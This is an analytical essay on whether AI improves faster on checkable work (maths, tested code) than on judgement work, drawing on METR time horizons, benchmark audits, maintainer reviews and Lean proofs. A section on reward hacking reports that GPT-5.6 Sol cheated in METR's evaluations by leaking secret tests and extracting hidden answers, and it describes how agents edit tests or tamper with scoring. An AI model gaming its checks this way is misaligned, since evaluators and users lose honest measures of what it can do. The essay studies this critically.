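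If GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks under 45 minutes, their 50% horizon on OSWorld 2.0 must be well below 45 minutes. For software, METR was by then running out of tasks long enough to test the leading models, and since May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. So a gap of twentyfold or more seems to have remained despite the jump in scores, though the two benchmarks tested different models and passing every checkpoint is a strict standard.

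The agents' failures look more like carelessness than clumsiness. They rarely had trouble with basic clicking or coding, but they lost track of stated constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped checking their work. They spent under 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

### Twenty times longer where the AI can check itself

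The expense claim belongs in the second of Greenblatt's three groups of tasks, because a company can score it for training but the agent filling in the form can't see the checkpoints. Software that comes with its own tests is in his first group. In a post for Redwood Research in the spring of 2026, he estimated that the 50% time horizon on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas was about 20 times the horizon on METR's own tasks, and he thought well over 100 times was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of four. He put the horizon for these easily checked tasks on 1 March 2026 at between a month and several years of human work.

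He based this on demonstrations, not on a benchmark. They included a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself, some hacking results, then-unpublished work by METR and Epoch AI, and his own experiments. In two of those experiments, he gave AI systems software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years. The systems did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, with poor code quality. He also tried an AI research task on something already well optimised, where progress depended on finding good ideas. The system made between a few days and a little over a week of progress. This task was as easy to check as the software projects, so something else must explain the large difference, and the need for ideas is the obvious candidate.

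The factor of 20 compares checkable tasks with other checkable tasks, since METR's tasks are also well specified and automatically scored. It doesn't measure the gap between checkable work and judgement work. Greenblatt attributed most of the difference to how easily the AI can check its own progress, how well the work suits small steps, and the fact that the METR tasks still unsolved aren't typical software engineering. He thought better prompting and tools for the models would close only a moderate part of it.

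He estimated that the horizon for a randomly chosen task inside an AI company is two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Multiplying the two estimates gives a horizon 40 to 60 times longer for easily checked software than for everyday work at an AI company. Both estimates are rough, and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty.

Greenblatt finds that AI systems have "quite bad" taste and judgement in many domains, especially those that are harder to train on with RL. He finds that their taste and judgement are improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to act as agents, but gives no figure for the difference. One explanation he considers is that taste comes either from RL in the same domain or from pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. He guesses that pretraining is advancing two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole.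 He also expected pretraining to speed up in 2026, which could narrow the difference.

### What higher reliability does to a horizon

All of those horizons are for a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept. METR's formula shows how much shorter they get at stricter rates. With the average slope of 0.6, going from 50% to 80% means going from even odds to odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 / 0.6 is 2.3 halvings of task length, or a factor of five. The other rates work out the same way. METR gives GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes:

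| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | For GPT-5, at the average slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | all of it | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | about 1/5 | 28 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/13 | 11 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/200 | 41 seconds |

METR publishes 80% horizons from each model's own fitted curve, which may not have exactly this slope. It doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

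The fall is steeper than in the earlier example of a system that makes mistakes at a constant rate, where the 80% horizon was about a third of the 50% one. Tasks of equal length aren't equally hard. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. It was like System A on the first two groups and like System B on the third, so retrying with a perfect checker could have helped only with the tasks where results were mixed.

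Greenblatt forecasts an even wider spread for easily checked software, with a 50% horizon of years to decades but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. At METR's average slope, a 50% horizon of two working years (4,000 hours) would come with a 90% horizon of about eight working weeks. A 90% horizon of only three working days would require a slope half as steep, meaning that success would fall more slowly as jobs got longer, but even short jobs would fail fairly often. If he is right, being able to check the work has increased the length of job AI can complete half the time far more than the length it can complete 90% of the time.

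METR is more optimistic about the trend. Its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher success rates. If the horizons all double every four months, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about nine months after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about two and a half years after the 50% horizon does. These lags are extrapolations, and they apply to tasks like METR's.

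### Mathematics reaches the ceiling

In mathematics, AI scores have risen sharply. FrontierMath, assembled by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a collection of very hard problems whose answers a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 83.0% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. QbitAI reports that Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models.

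The scores at the start and end of that rise come from slightly different versions of the test. Epoch issued a corrected version in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The corrections may explain some of the gain, since a faulty answer key marks correct answers wrong, but they can't explain most of a rise from 5% to 98%. OpenAI also says Astra helped with new results, including a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, down from the previous best of 240. This makes it hard to attribute the scores to practice at exam questions alone.

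No judgement benchmark has a comparable record, but some have moved quickly too.

### How judgement work scores

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, is probably the best-known attempt to measure professional work. According to gentic.news, it covers 44 occupations, and experts judge finished work such as reports or spreadsheets without knowing who made it. The score is the share of comparisons in which the experts rate the model's work at least as good as a professional's. Skila AI reports that GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% in March 2026.

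The 83.0% score on GDPval suggests that AI can do some judgement work, but it comes from one way of marking. Agents' Last Exam also tests professional work, with over 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 subfields, but its tasks are marked by programs and judging models that compare the agent's output with hidden reference solutions, as *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) explains. In June 2026 the best system, which used GPT-5.5, passed 24.0% of the tasks, with an average score of 42.8%, and most systems passed none at the hardest level, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. GPT-5.5 is a later model than the one that got 83.0% on GDPval.

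The tasks and the marking both differ, so nobody can say how much of that 59-point difference comes from each. An expert choosing between two reports may prefer the clearer one even if it contains an error, while a grader with a reference solution will fail the report for that error. Someone could cite GDPval to argue that AI has mastered professional work, or Agents' Last Exam, from a few months later, to argue the opposite.

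OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. The gain on Agents' Last Exam was 5.2 points, on a measure that gives partial credit. These are real gains for two and a half months, but OpenAI chose the tasks for GDPval v2 and ran the test itself.

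Human graders can also produce ratings that are useless for this purpose. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), they ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first at building interactive 3D scenes, with 1,318 points against 1,271 for Claude Fable 5.2. If the points work like chess ratings, as they appear to, graders would prefer Astra's work to Fable's about 57% of the time. But such ratings only rank models against one another, so they would look much the same whether all the models were excellent or all were poor.

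### The same two models on the same day

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives scores for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on several dozen tests, which allows a rough comparison of gains across tests using the same two models. A rise from 83% to 98% is hard to compare directly with a rise from 37% to 58%, so the last column shows what share of the gap between Sol's score and 100% Astra closed.

| Test | Kind of work | Sol | Astra | Distance made up |
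|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 86% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 37.3% | 57.9% | 33% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (partial credit) | Computer use | 65.7% | 72.6% | 20% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work | 53.6% | 59.3% | 12% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Coding | 47.5% | 53.3% | 11% |
| HealthBench Professional | Health | 60.5% | 63.4% | 7% |
| DeepSWE | Coding | 72.7% | 74.1% | 5% |
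| Internal design tasks | Design | 47.4% | 50.0% | 5% |

Mathematics is at the top of the table, and health and design are near the bottom, as verifier's law would predict, but coding is spread over most of it. Scores on one coding test, DeepSWE, improved no more than design scores did. DeepSWE might contain problems that no model can pass because their tests are faulty, or it might reward something that Astra's training didn't improve. The variation among coding tests is about as large as the difference between the better coding result and the judgement results.

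These are eight tests out of many, all from the company that sells the model, and they compare only one model with its successor. A language model, GPT-5.4, grades HealthBench Professional. If its grades miss improvements that a doctor would notice, the score will rise too slowly.

### Has consistency kept pace with accuracy?

A rising average does not show whether models have become dependable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used twelve metrics to measure four aspects of reliability borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: whether a system behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with small disturbances, whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how much damage its failures do.

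The researchers tested their models on two sets of tasks, with five attempts at each task. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding and combining information from the web. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and booking changes. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

If a model succeeds on a task with probability p, its consistency on that task is

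(2p − 1)²

which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if its chances are even. System A, which fixes the same 60 bugs every time, would score 1. System B, with a 60% chance on every bug, would score (0.2)² = 0.04. (With only five attempts per task, luck would raise B's measured score to about 0.23 on average.)

Over those 24 months, accuracy rose a great deal but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Consistency stayed low, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Recent models' stated confidence matches their success rates more closely than before, and they break the rules of the customer-service task less often. But on GAIA they have become no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can still make many of them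 fail.

A model that fails every task on every attempt gets a perfect score on the consistency metric. As a model improves from very poor to mediocre, it succeeds on some attempts at tasks it used to fail every time, so its consistency falls even though users are better off. Small models' good consistency is therefore less impressive than it sounds. A buyer would care more about the share of tasks that a model gets right on every attempt, which can rise while the consistency metric stays flat.

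This also explains why METR finds that 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons while Rabanser and colleagues find little progress. A model could reach a given 80% horizon by solving the same four in five tasks of that length on every attempt, or by solving every task of that length on four in five attempts. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measure to distinguish these two cases, which METR's does not.

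Newer figures from OpenAI suggest that consistency is improving on at least some checkable work, though much less than capability. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. Astra solved 88.0% and 99.2%. The share of tasks left unsolved after four attempts therefore fell from 31.3% to 0.8%. On the tasks each model could solve within four attempts, the average success rate in a single attempt rose from about 81% to 89%.

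The other figure is from AA-AnalystAgent, a set of questions about real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of them correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI results reported by IBTimes UK. Its accuracy on a single attempt must be between 62.5%, if it always got the other questions wrong, and 91%, if all the questions were equally hard for it. Where the true figure lies in that range matters a good deal, because an analyst whose answers to more than a few questions changed from one day to the next wouldn't keep the job for long.

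GAIA and τ-bench both have answer keys, so the slow progress in reliability that Rabanser and colleagues found was on checkable tasks. This counts against the premise that checkable rewards improve reliability along with capability. The evidence is weak, because they used only two benchmarks with one set-up for each, and the agents couldn't consult the answer keys as they worked. But nobody has shown that the premise holds for agents.

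### Effort, data and the choice of tasks

AI has advanced extremely fast in mathematics and much of coding, and this is the best-established part of the gap. AI can also fairly clearly complete far longer jobs in software with good tests than in ordinary office work on a computer. The evidence that judgement has improved *more slowly* is weaker, consisting of Greenblatt's impressions and scattered scores from benchmarks with different marking methods. Even if judgement has improved more slowly, three things other than the lack of a checker could have caused it.

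The most obvious other explanation is training effort. Computer use was just as checkable in early 2025, when models were bad at it, as in 2026, when they passed the human baseline on short tasks. Something other than checkability must therefore explain the improvement, perhaps better vision, better tools or more training on the task. OpenAI now says that it trained GPT-6 Astra specifically for professional settings. If scores on professional work rise quickly over the next year, effort will look like a larger part of the explanation than it does now.

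The effect of training data is harder to separate out. The internet is full of working code and solved maths problems. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that complete workflows from real companies are rarely public, because they contain private information and depend on in-house tools. A model may be bad at expense claims partly because its training data contains so few of them.

The choice of tasks distorts the comparison. METR suspects that people build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve, in which case even a wide survey of benchmarks would overstate progress. A better test would use tasks that are easy to check but that no company has reason to train on. If models did poorly on those, commercial incentives would explain more of the gap than verifiability does. Karpathy expects there are many such tasks, but he hasn't measured how models do on them.

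## When the tests pass, is the work right?

The coding benchmarks in the previous section count a task as done when its tests pass, but a change to a software project also has to follow the project's conventions, leave the rest of the program working, and be clear enough for someone else to modify later. Tests catch some damage to the rest of the program but almost no unclear code or breaches of convention, so people still have to read the code before they accept it.

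### What maintainers thought of code that passed

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code as it stood at the time, and writes a fix. A program then runs hidden tests taken from the original human fix. In March 2026 METR published a study of whether the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes go into the code, would accept the AI-written fixes.

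Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The changes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the latest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. As a baseline, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted.

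The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human fixes, so their decisions are a noisy check too. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 35 percentage points below the automatic score before the adjustment and 24 points below it afterwards. These gaps imply that, on average, about 58% of the models' changes passed the tests and about 33% were acceptable by the maintainers' adjusted judgement. By that standard, more than a third of the unacceptable changes passed the tests, far more than the 10% in the earlier arithmetic on imperfect checkers.

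Many of the rejected changes worked but were badly written, for example verbose or out of line with the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere in the project. Some didn't fix the reported problem, which was what the tests were meant to check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more changes that didn't fix the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many changes that would once have failed the tests passed them and had problems only with code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality.

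The difference looks larger when measured in time horizons. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon at about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. These figures are rough because most tasks in the benchmark are similar in length, so METR had to extrapolate.

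The study gave the agents only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and try again, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The maintainers may have recognised some of the old human fixes, which would have raised the baseline and made the AI look worse. On the other hand, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the AI because it would often have failed that requirement. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the 24-point gap may not hold for the models of late 2026.

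METR also found that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score. This is direct but weak evidence that AI improves more slowly at the parts of programming that can't be checked automatically than at those that can. When METR kept only the models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' rate rose faster than the automatic score.

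In an earlier, smaller METR study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its attempts and found none that a project could accept as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and the reviewers estimated that each would take a person 26 minutes on average to fix. The original tasks had taken people about 80 minutes on average, so the agent had done a good part of the work, but a person would still have had to review and fix its code.

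### Tests that reject good work

Tests can also fail a solution that is perfectly good. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly of two kinds:

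- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded details that the description never mentioned. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so any fix that gave the function another name, or didn't need it, failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra work. One human fix had repaired three bugs at once, and its tests checked all three, but the model received the description of only one.

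That makes 82 faulty problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the remaining problems but none of these would score 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left only about 3 percentage points for real progress.

METR had also checked whether tests rejected valid fixes. In a sample of failed changes covering 27 problems, its maintainers found only one problem where this had happened. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing. As models improve, they solve more of the sound problems, so faulty ones make up a growing share of the problems they still fail. A failure by a very good model may therefore be poor evidence that its answer was wrong.

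A model can also pass a strict test from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named "edit_only" that the description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions, which means each had seen at least part of the benchmark in training.

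OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a panel of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

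If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 points of that 80.3% came from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

Errors in the two directions can hide each other. Suppose a checker rejects a share r of right answers and accepts a share f of wrong ones. A system that is right with probability p then scores

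p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

With p = 60%, r = 20% and f = 30%, the score is 48% + 12% = 60%. The score equals p even though the checker has misjudged 24 of every 100 answers, because the 12 correct answers it rejected offset the 12 wrong ones it accepted. These errors don't matter to someone who only wants the average, but they are a problem for a developer who trains a model on the verdicts, or for an agent that keeps retrying until its tests pass.

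### Passing without doing the task

Both of these kinds of error can occur even when a model is trying to solve the problem. In reward hacking, the model gets a passing score without solving it. Besides hard-coding the expected values, an agent with access to the machine may be able to edit the tests, find the expected answers in a file, or interfere with the program that computes the score. Developers can hide the tests and lock the files, but a more capable agent may find a way around these protections.

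METR (2026) ran into this problem in June 2026 while trying to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent set-up. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

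The horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the highest figure is nearly seven working weeks. To see why the three rules give such different figures, suppose Sol cheats on a task that would take a person 20 hours. Counting this as a failure assumes Sol couldn't have done it honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could. Leaving the attempt out avoids both assumptions, but METR has few tasks that long, and for several of them it would have had no data left.

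METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other scores OpenAI had shared, and concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. The lowest figure is probably the most useful for deciding whether to rely on the model, since copying answers from a hidden file won't help on a job that has no such file. Even that figure could be too high, because any cheating METR missed still counted as success. According to METR, the rate of cheating also depends on how the instructions are worded, so a customer with different prompts might see more or less of it.

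### What a proof assistant certifies

A mathematical proof should be safer to rely on than a test suite because it covers every case rather than only some, but proofs written in ordinary prose take a lot of work to check. First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, consists of ten research-level problems set by specialists. According to The Sociable, AI systems confidently offered proofs of all ten, but only two held up when experts reviewed them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without experts.

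Lean, a proof assistant, removes most of this labour once someone has written the theorem and its proof as code. It catches a sign error on page 200. But it confirms only that the proof establishes the theorem as coded, which may not be what the mathematician meant.

The twin prime conjecture is the unproven claim that infinitely many pairs of primes, such as 11 and 13, differ by 2. Someone might write it in Lean as "for every number n, there are primes p and q, both larger than n, that differ by at most 2". The mistake is easy to miss: the statement doesn't require p and q to be different numbers. If p = q, the difference is zero, so the statement follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept that proof, but the conjecture would still be unproven.

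Epoch AI faced this risk when it assembled a benchmark of 68 open problems with Lean as the checker. A Google project had written 50 of the statements, and Epoch had AI write the remaining 18. They passed an initial review, but Epoch noted that its staff aren't Lean experts and that errors may remain. If one of those statements is easier than the open problem it is meant to express, a model could get credit for solving the problem without having solved it.

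A formal proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize, together with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the result probably stands, but Lean didn't check the argument in the paper.

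Lean cannot check whether a result is original. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* came with a Lean certificate for each result, but Scientific American found experts who said that two of the most exciting ones used existing ideas without citing them properly.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published what it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI calls the collection raw research data and warns that the other results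 may contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs in some and correcting claims or citations in others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with catching the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

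Seventeen manuscripts out of 722 is 2.4%, but this isn't an error rate, because it counts only the problems that someone found and OpenAI acted on in the first days, when most of the collection had hardly any readers. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the proofs that nobody has put into Lean.

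Reviewers have complained about the writing at least as much as about mistakes. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described a senior colleague who couldn't follow the paper on one of his own favourite problems. Another manuscript contains a proposed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, which nobody had finished checking by late November. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that it had simplified his work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article.

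A Lean proof of the right statement is enough to show that a theorem is true, even if the proof is unreadable. But mathematicians usually also want to understand the proof, because they use the ideas in one proof to find the next. Similarly, the maintainers rejected working code that they would have struggled to build on.

### Can better tests and human feedback close the gap?

METR suspects that better instructions would fix many of the code-quality problems. In its earlier study, the code that passed the tests needed less than half an hour of repairs, and an agent that received a maintainer's comments might well have made some of those repairs. AI can also help improve the checkers. OpenAI's agents, for example, identified 200 broken benchmark tasks.

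Joel Becker, one of the study's researchers, argues that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap closes quickly. At that pace, the time horizon by maintainers' standards would rise from 8 minutes to 50, the current horizon by the tests, in about 2.6 doublings, or 8 to 16 months. But if the ratio between the two horizons stays the same, the horizon by the tests will have grown by the same factor, and the gap would persist as a delay of roughly a year. That is a short wait for an employer, but anyone reading a benchmark score would still have to discount it.

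Better tests take a lot of expert time. SWE-bench Verified was itself a repaired version of an older benchmark. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept the best 500, but at least 16% of those still turned out to be faulty. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade as a whole, and admits that this takes a lot of resources. A maintainer's feedback can make finished code acceptable, but it also takes expert time, so it can't be used to score thousands of training attempts overnight.

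The reply is more convincing for mathematics. Mint reports that OpenAI's model needed about 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes solution and only 17 more to write it in Lean and verify it. If formalisation stays that quick, most new results could come with a Lean proof, and people would only have to check that the statement and its definitions express what was intended, which is far less work than reading the proof. OpenAI's claimed proof of another prize problem, on the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics, is 1,147 pages long, and five physicists are checking that it is correct before they release it.

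Unlike a theorem, most software has no exact statement of what would count as correct, so whether a change is acceptable depends partly on the reviewer's judgement. When METR showed its four maintainers human-written fixes that the three projects had already accepted, the maintainers rejected about a third overall.

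## Can training improve work that has no automatic check?

A company can't automatically test its model's business advice. To improve the advice, it can train the model on checkable tasks such as mathematics and hope the improvement carries over, or it can build a substitute for the missing check, usually a second model that grades the answers. Amodei thinks the carry-over is already substantial, while Karpathy doesn't count on it. A controlled experiment on small models gives some support to both views.

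### What mathematics training does for conversation

Developers often train a model's conversation with a reward model, a second model that has learned from human preferences to score answers without an answer key. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give scores that predict their choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

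If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the reward model predicts that people would choose A 73% of the time. With a two-point lead, the predicted share rises to 88%. The reward model can then score any number of answers without further human work.

Training with a reward model usually differs from RLVR in both the prompts and the source of the score, so comparing the two methods doesn't show which difference matters. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the source of the score separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts each, using the same algorithm. The prompts were competition maths problems, questions from many subjects (mostly scientific), or ordinary requests to a chatbot. The score came either from comparing the final answer with a key or from a reward model that wasn't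 given a key.

| Training prompts | Source of score | Maths (MATH-500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | none | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths | Answer key | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Many subjects | Answer key | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
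| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The conversation scores are the share of comparisons in which a judging model prefers the trained model's reply to a reference reply.

The second row gives some support to the view that skills carry over. Maths training with no chat prompts raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 29.9%, which is 45% of the gain from chat training. On Arena-Hard, the figure was 71%. Yin and colleagues also trained another copy of the model to imitate 5,000 example conversations, and it scored only 2.6% on AlpacaEval, so learning the form of a chat reply probably doesn't explain the gains from maths training.

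But the gain stopped early. General-Reasoner, a model of the same size that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval, about the same as the model trained on 5,000 maths problems. The extra practice didn't help, presumably because an answer key gives clear and baffling explanations the same score if both reach the right answer. On the questions from many subjects, replacing the key with the reward model raised the AlpacaEval score by 12.7 points and changed no maths score by more than 1.5 points. On competition maths, the same replacement added only 4.4 points, perhaps because good solutions to a maths problem don't differ much in other ways.

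The last row fits poorly with verifier's law. The model trained on chat, with no answer key, did as well at maths as the one trained on maths. (With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the 0.6-point difference is within the noise.) Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognise correct reasoning. Alternatively, the starting model may already have been able to do most of this maths, so that almost any sensible reward would have brought it out. Training on only 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH-500 score from 71.6% to 76.4%. This explanation would fit the evidence that RLVR mostly makes a model more consistent on problems it can already sometimes solve. If it is right, the result may not hold for problems at the edge of a model's ability. The hardest test in the experiment, three years of AIME papers, doesn't settle the question,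 because maths training scored higher than chat training in the 4-billion-parameter model (14.3% to 11.7%) but lower in a version twice the size (13.5% to 15.7%).

Training on checkable tasks can also undo some of the gains from chat training. When Yin and colleagues gave the chat-trained model a further round of maths training, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%. Training on maths first and chat second produced the best MATH-500 score of any 4-billion-parameter run (83.2%) and a high Arena-Hard score, but only 48.8% on AlpacaEval.

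The conversation scores are less trustworthy than the maths scores because they depend heavily on the judge. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge, the maths-trained model's AlpacaEval score dropped from 29.9% to 8.9% and the chat-trained model's from 61.2% to 21.9%. The chat-trained model still scored higher, but its training closely resembled the test, since both scored its answers using imitations of human taste, though different ones.

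A judge could also prefer a reply that gives bad advice, such as a charming answer about Brazil that would ruin the firm. The experiment also used only small models writing single replies of limited length, with no agents and no extended reasoning. Amodei's claim is about far larger models trained on many kinds of task. I expect training to carry over more in those models, but results from a 4-billion-parameter model can't show whether it does.

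### Scoring an answer with a rubric

A reward model returns a single number with no explanation. A rubric instead breaks the judgement into a list of criteria, which a judging model applies one at a time. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the method, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) say each criterion should be explicit and checkable independently of the others. The aim is to replace one question that needs judgement ("Is this good medical advice?") with several that need much less ("Does the answer tell the patient to see a doctor today?").

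Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models this way on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. A language model wrote a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer, and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. One of their scoring methods gives these labels the weights 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, and the reward is

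reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a patient writes that it has hurt to urinate for two days and that she now has a fever and back pain. An invented rubric for this question, applied to one answer, might look like this:

| Criterion | Label | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a kidney infection as a likely cause | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Tells her to see a doctor the same day | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
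| Asks whether she is pregnant | Important | 0.7 | No |
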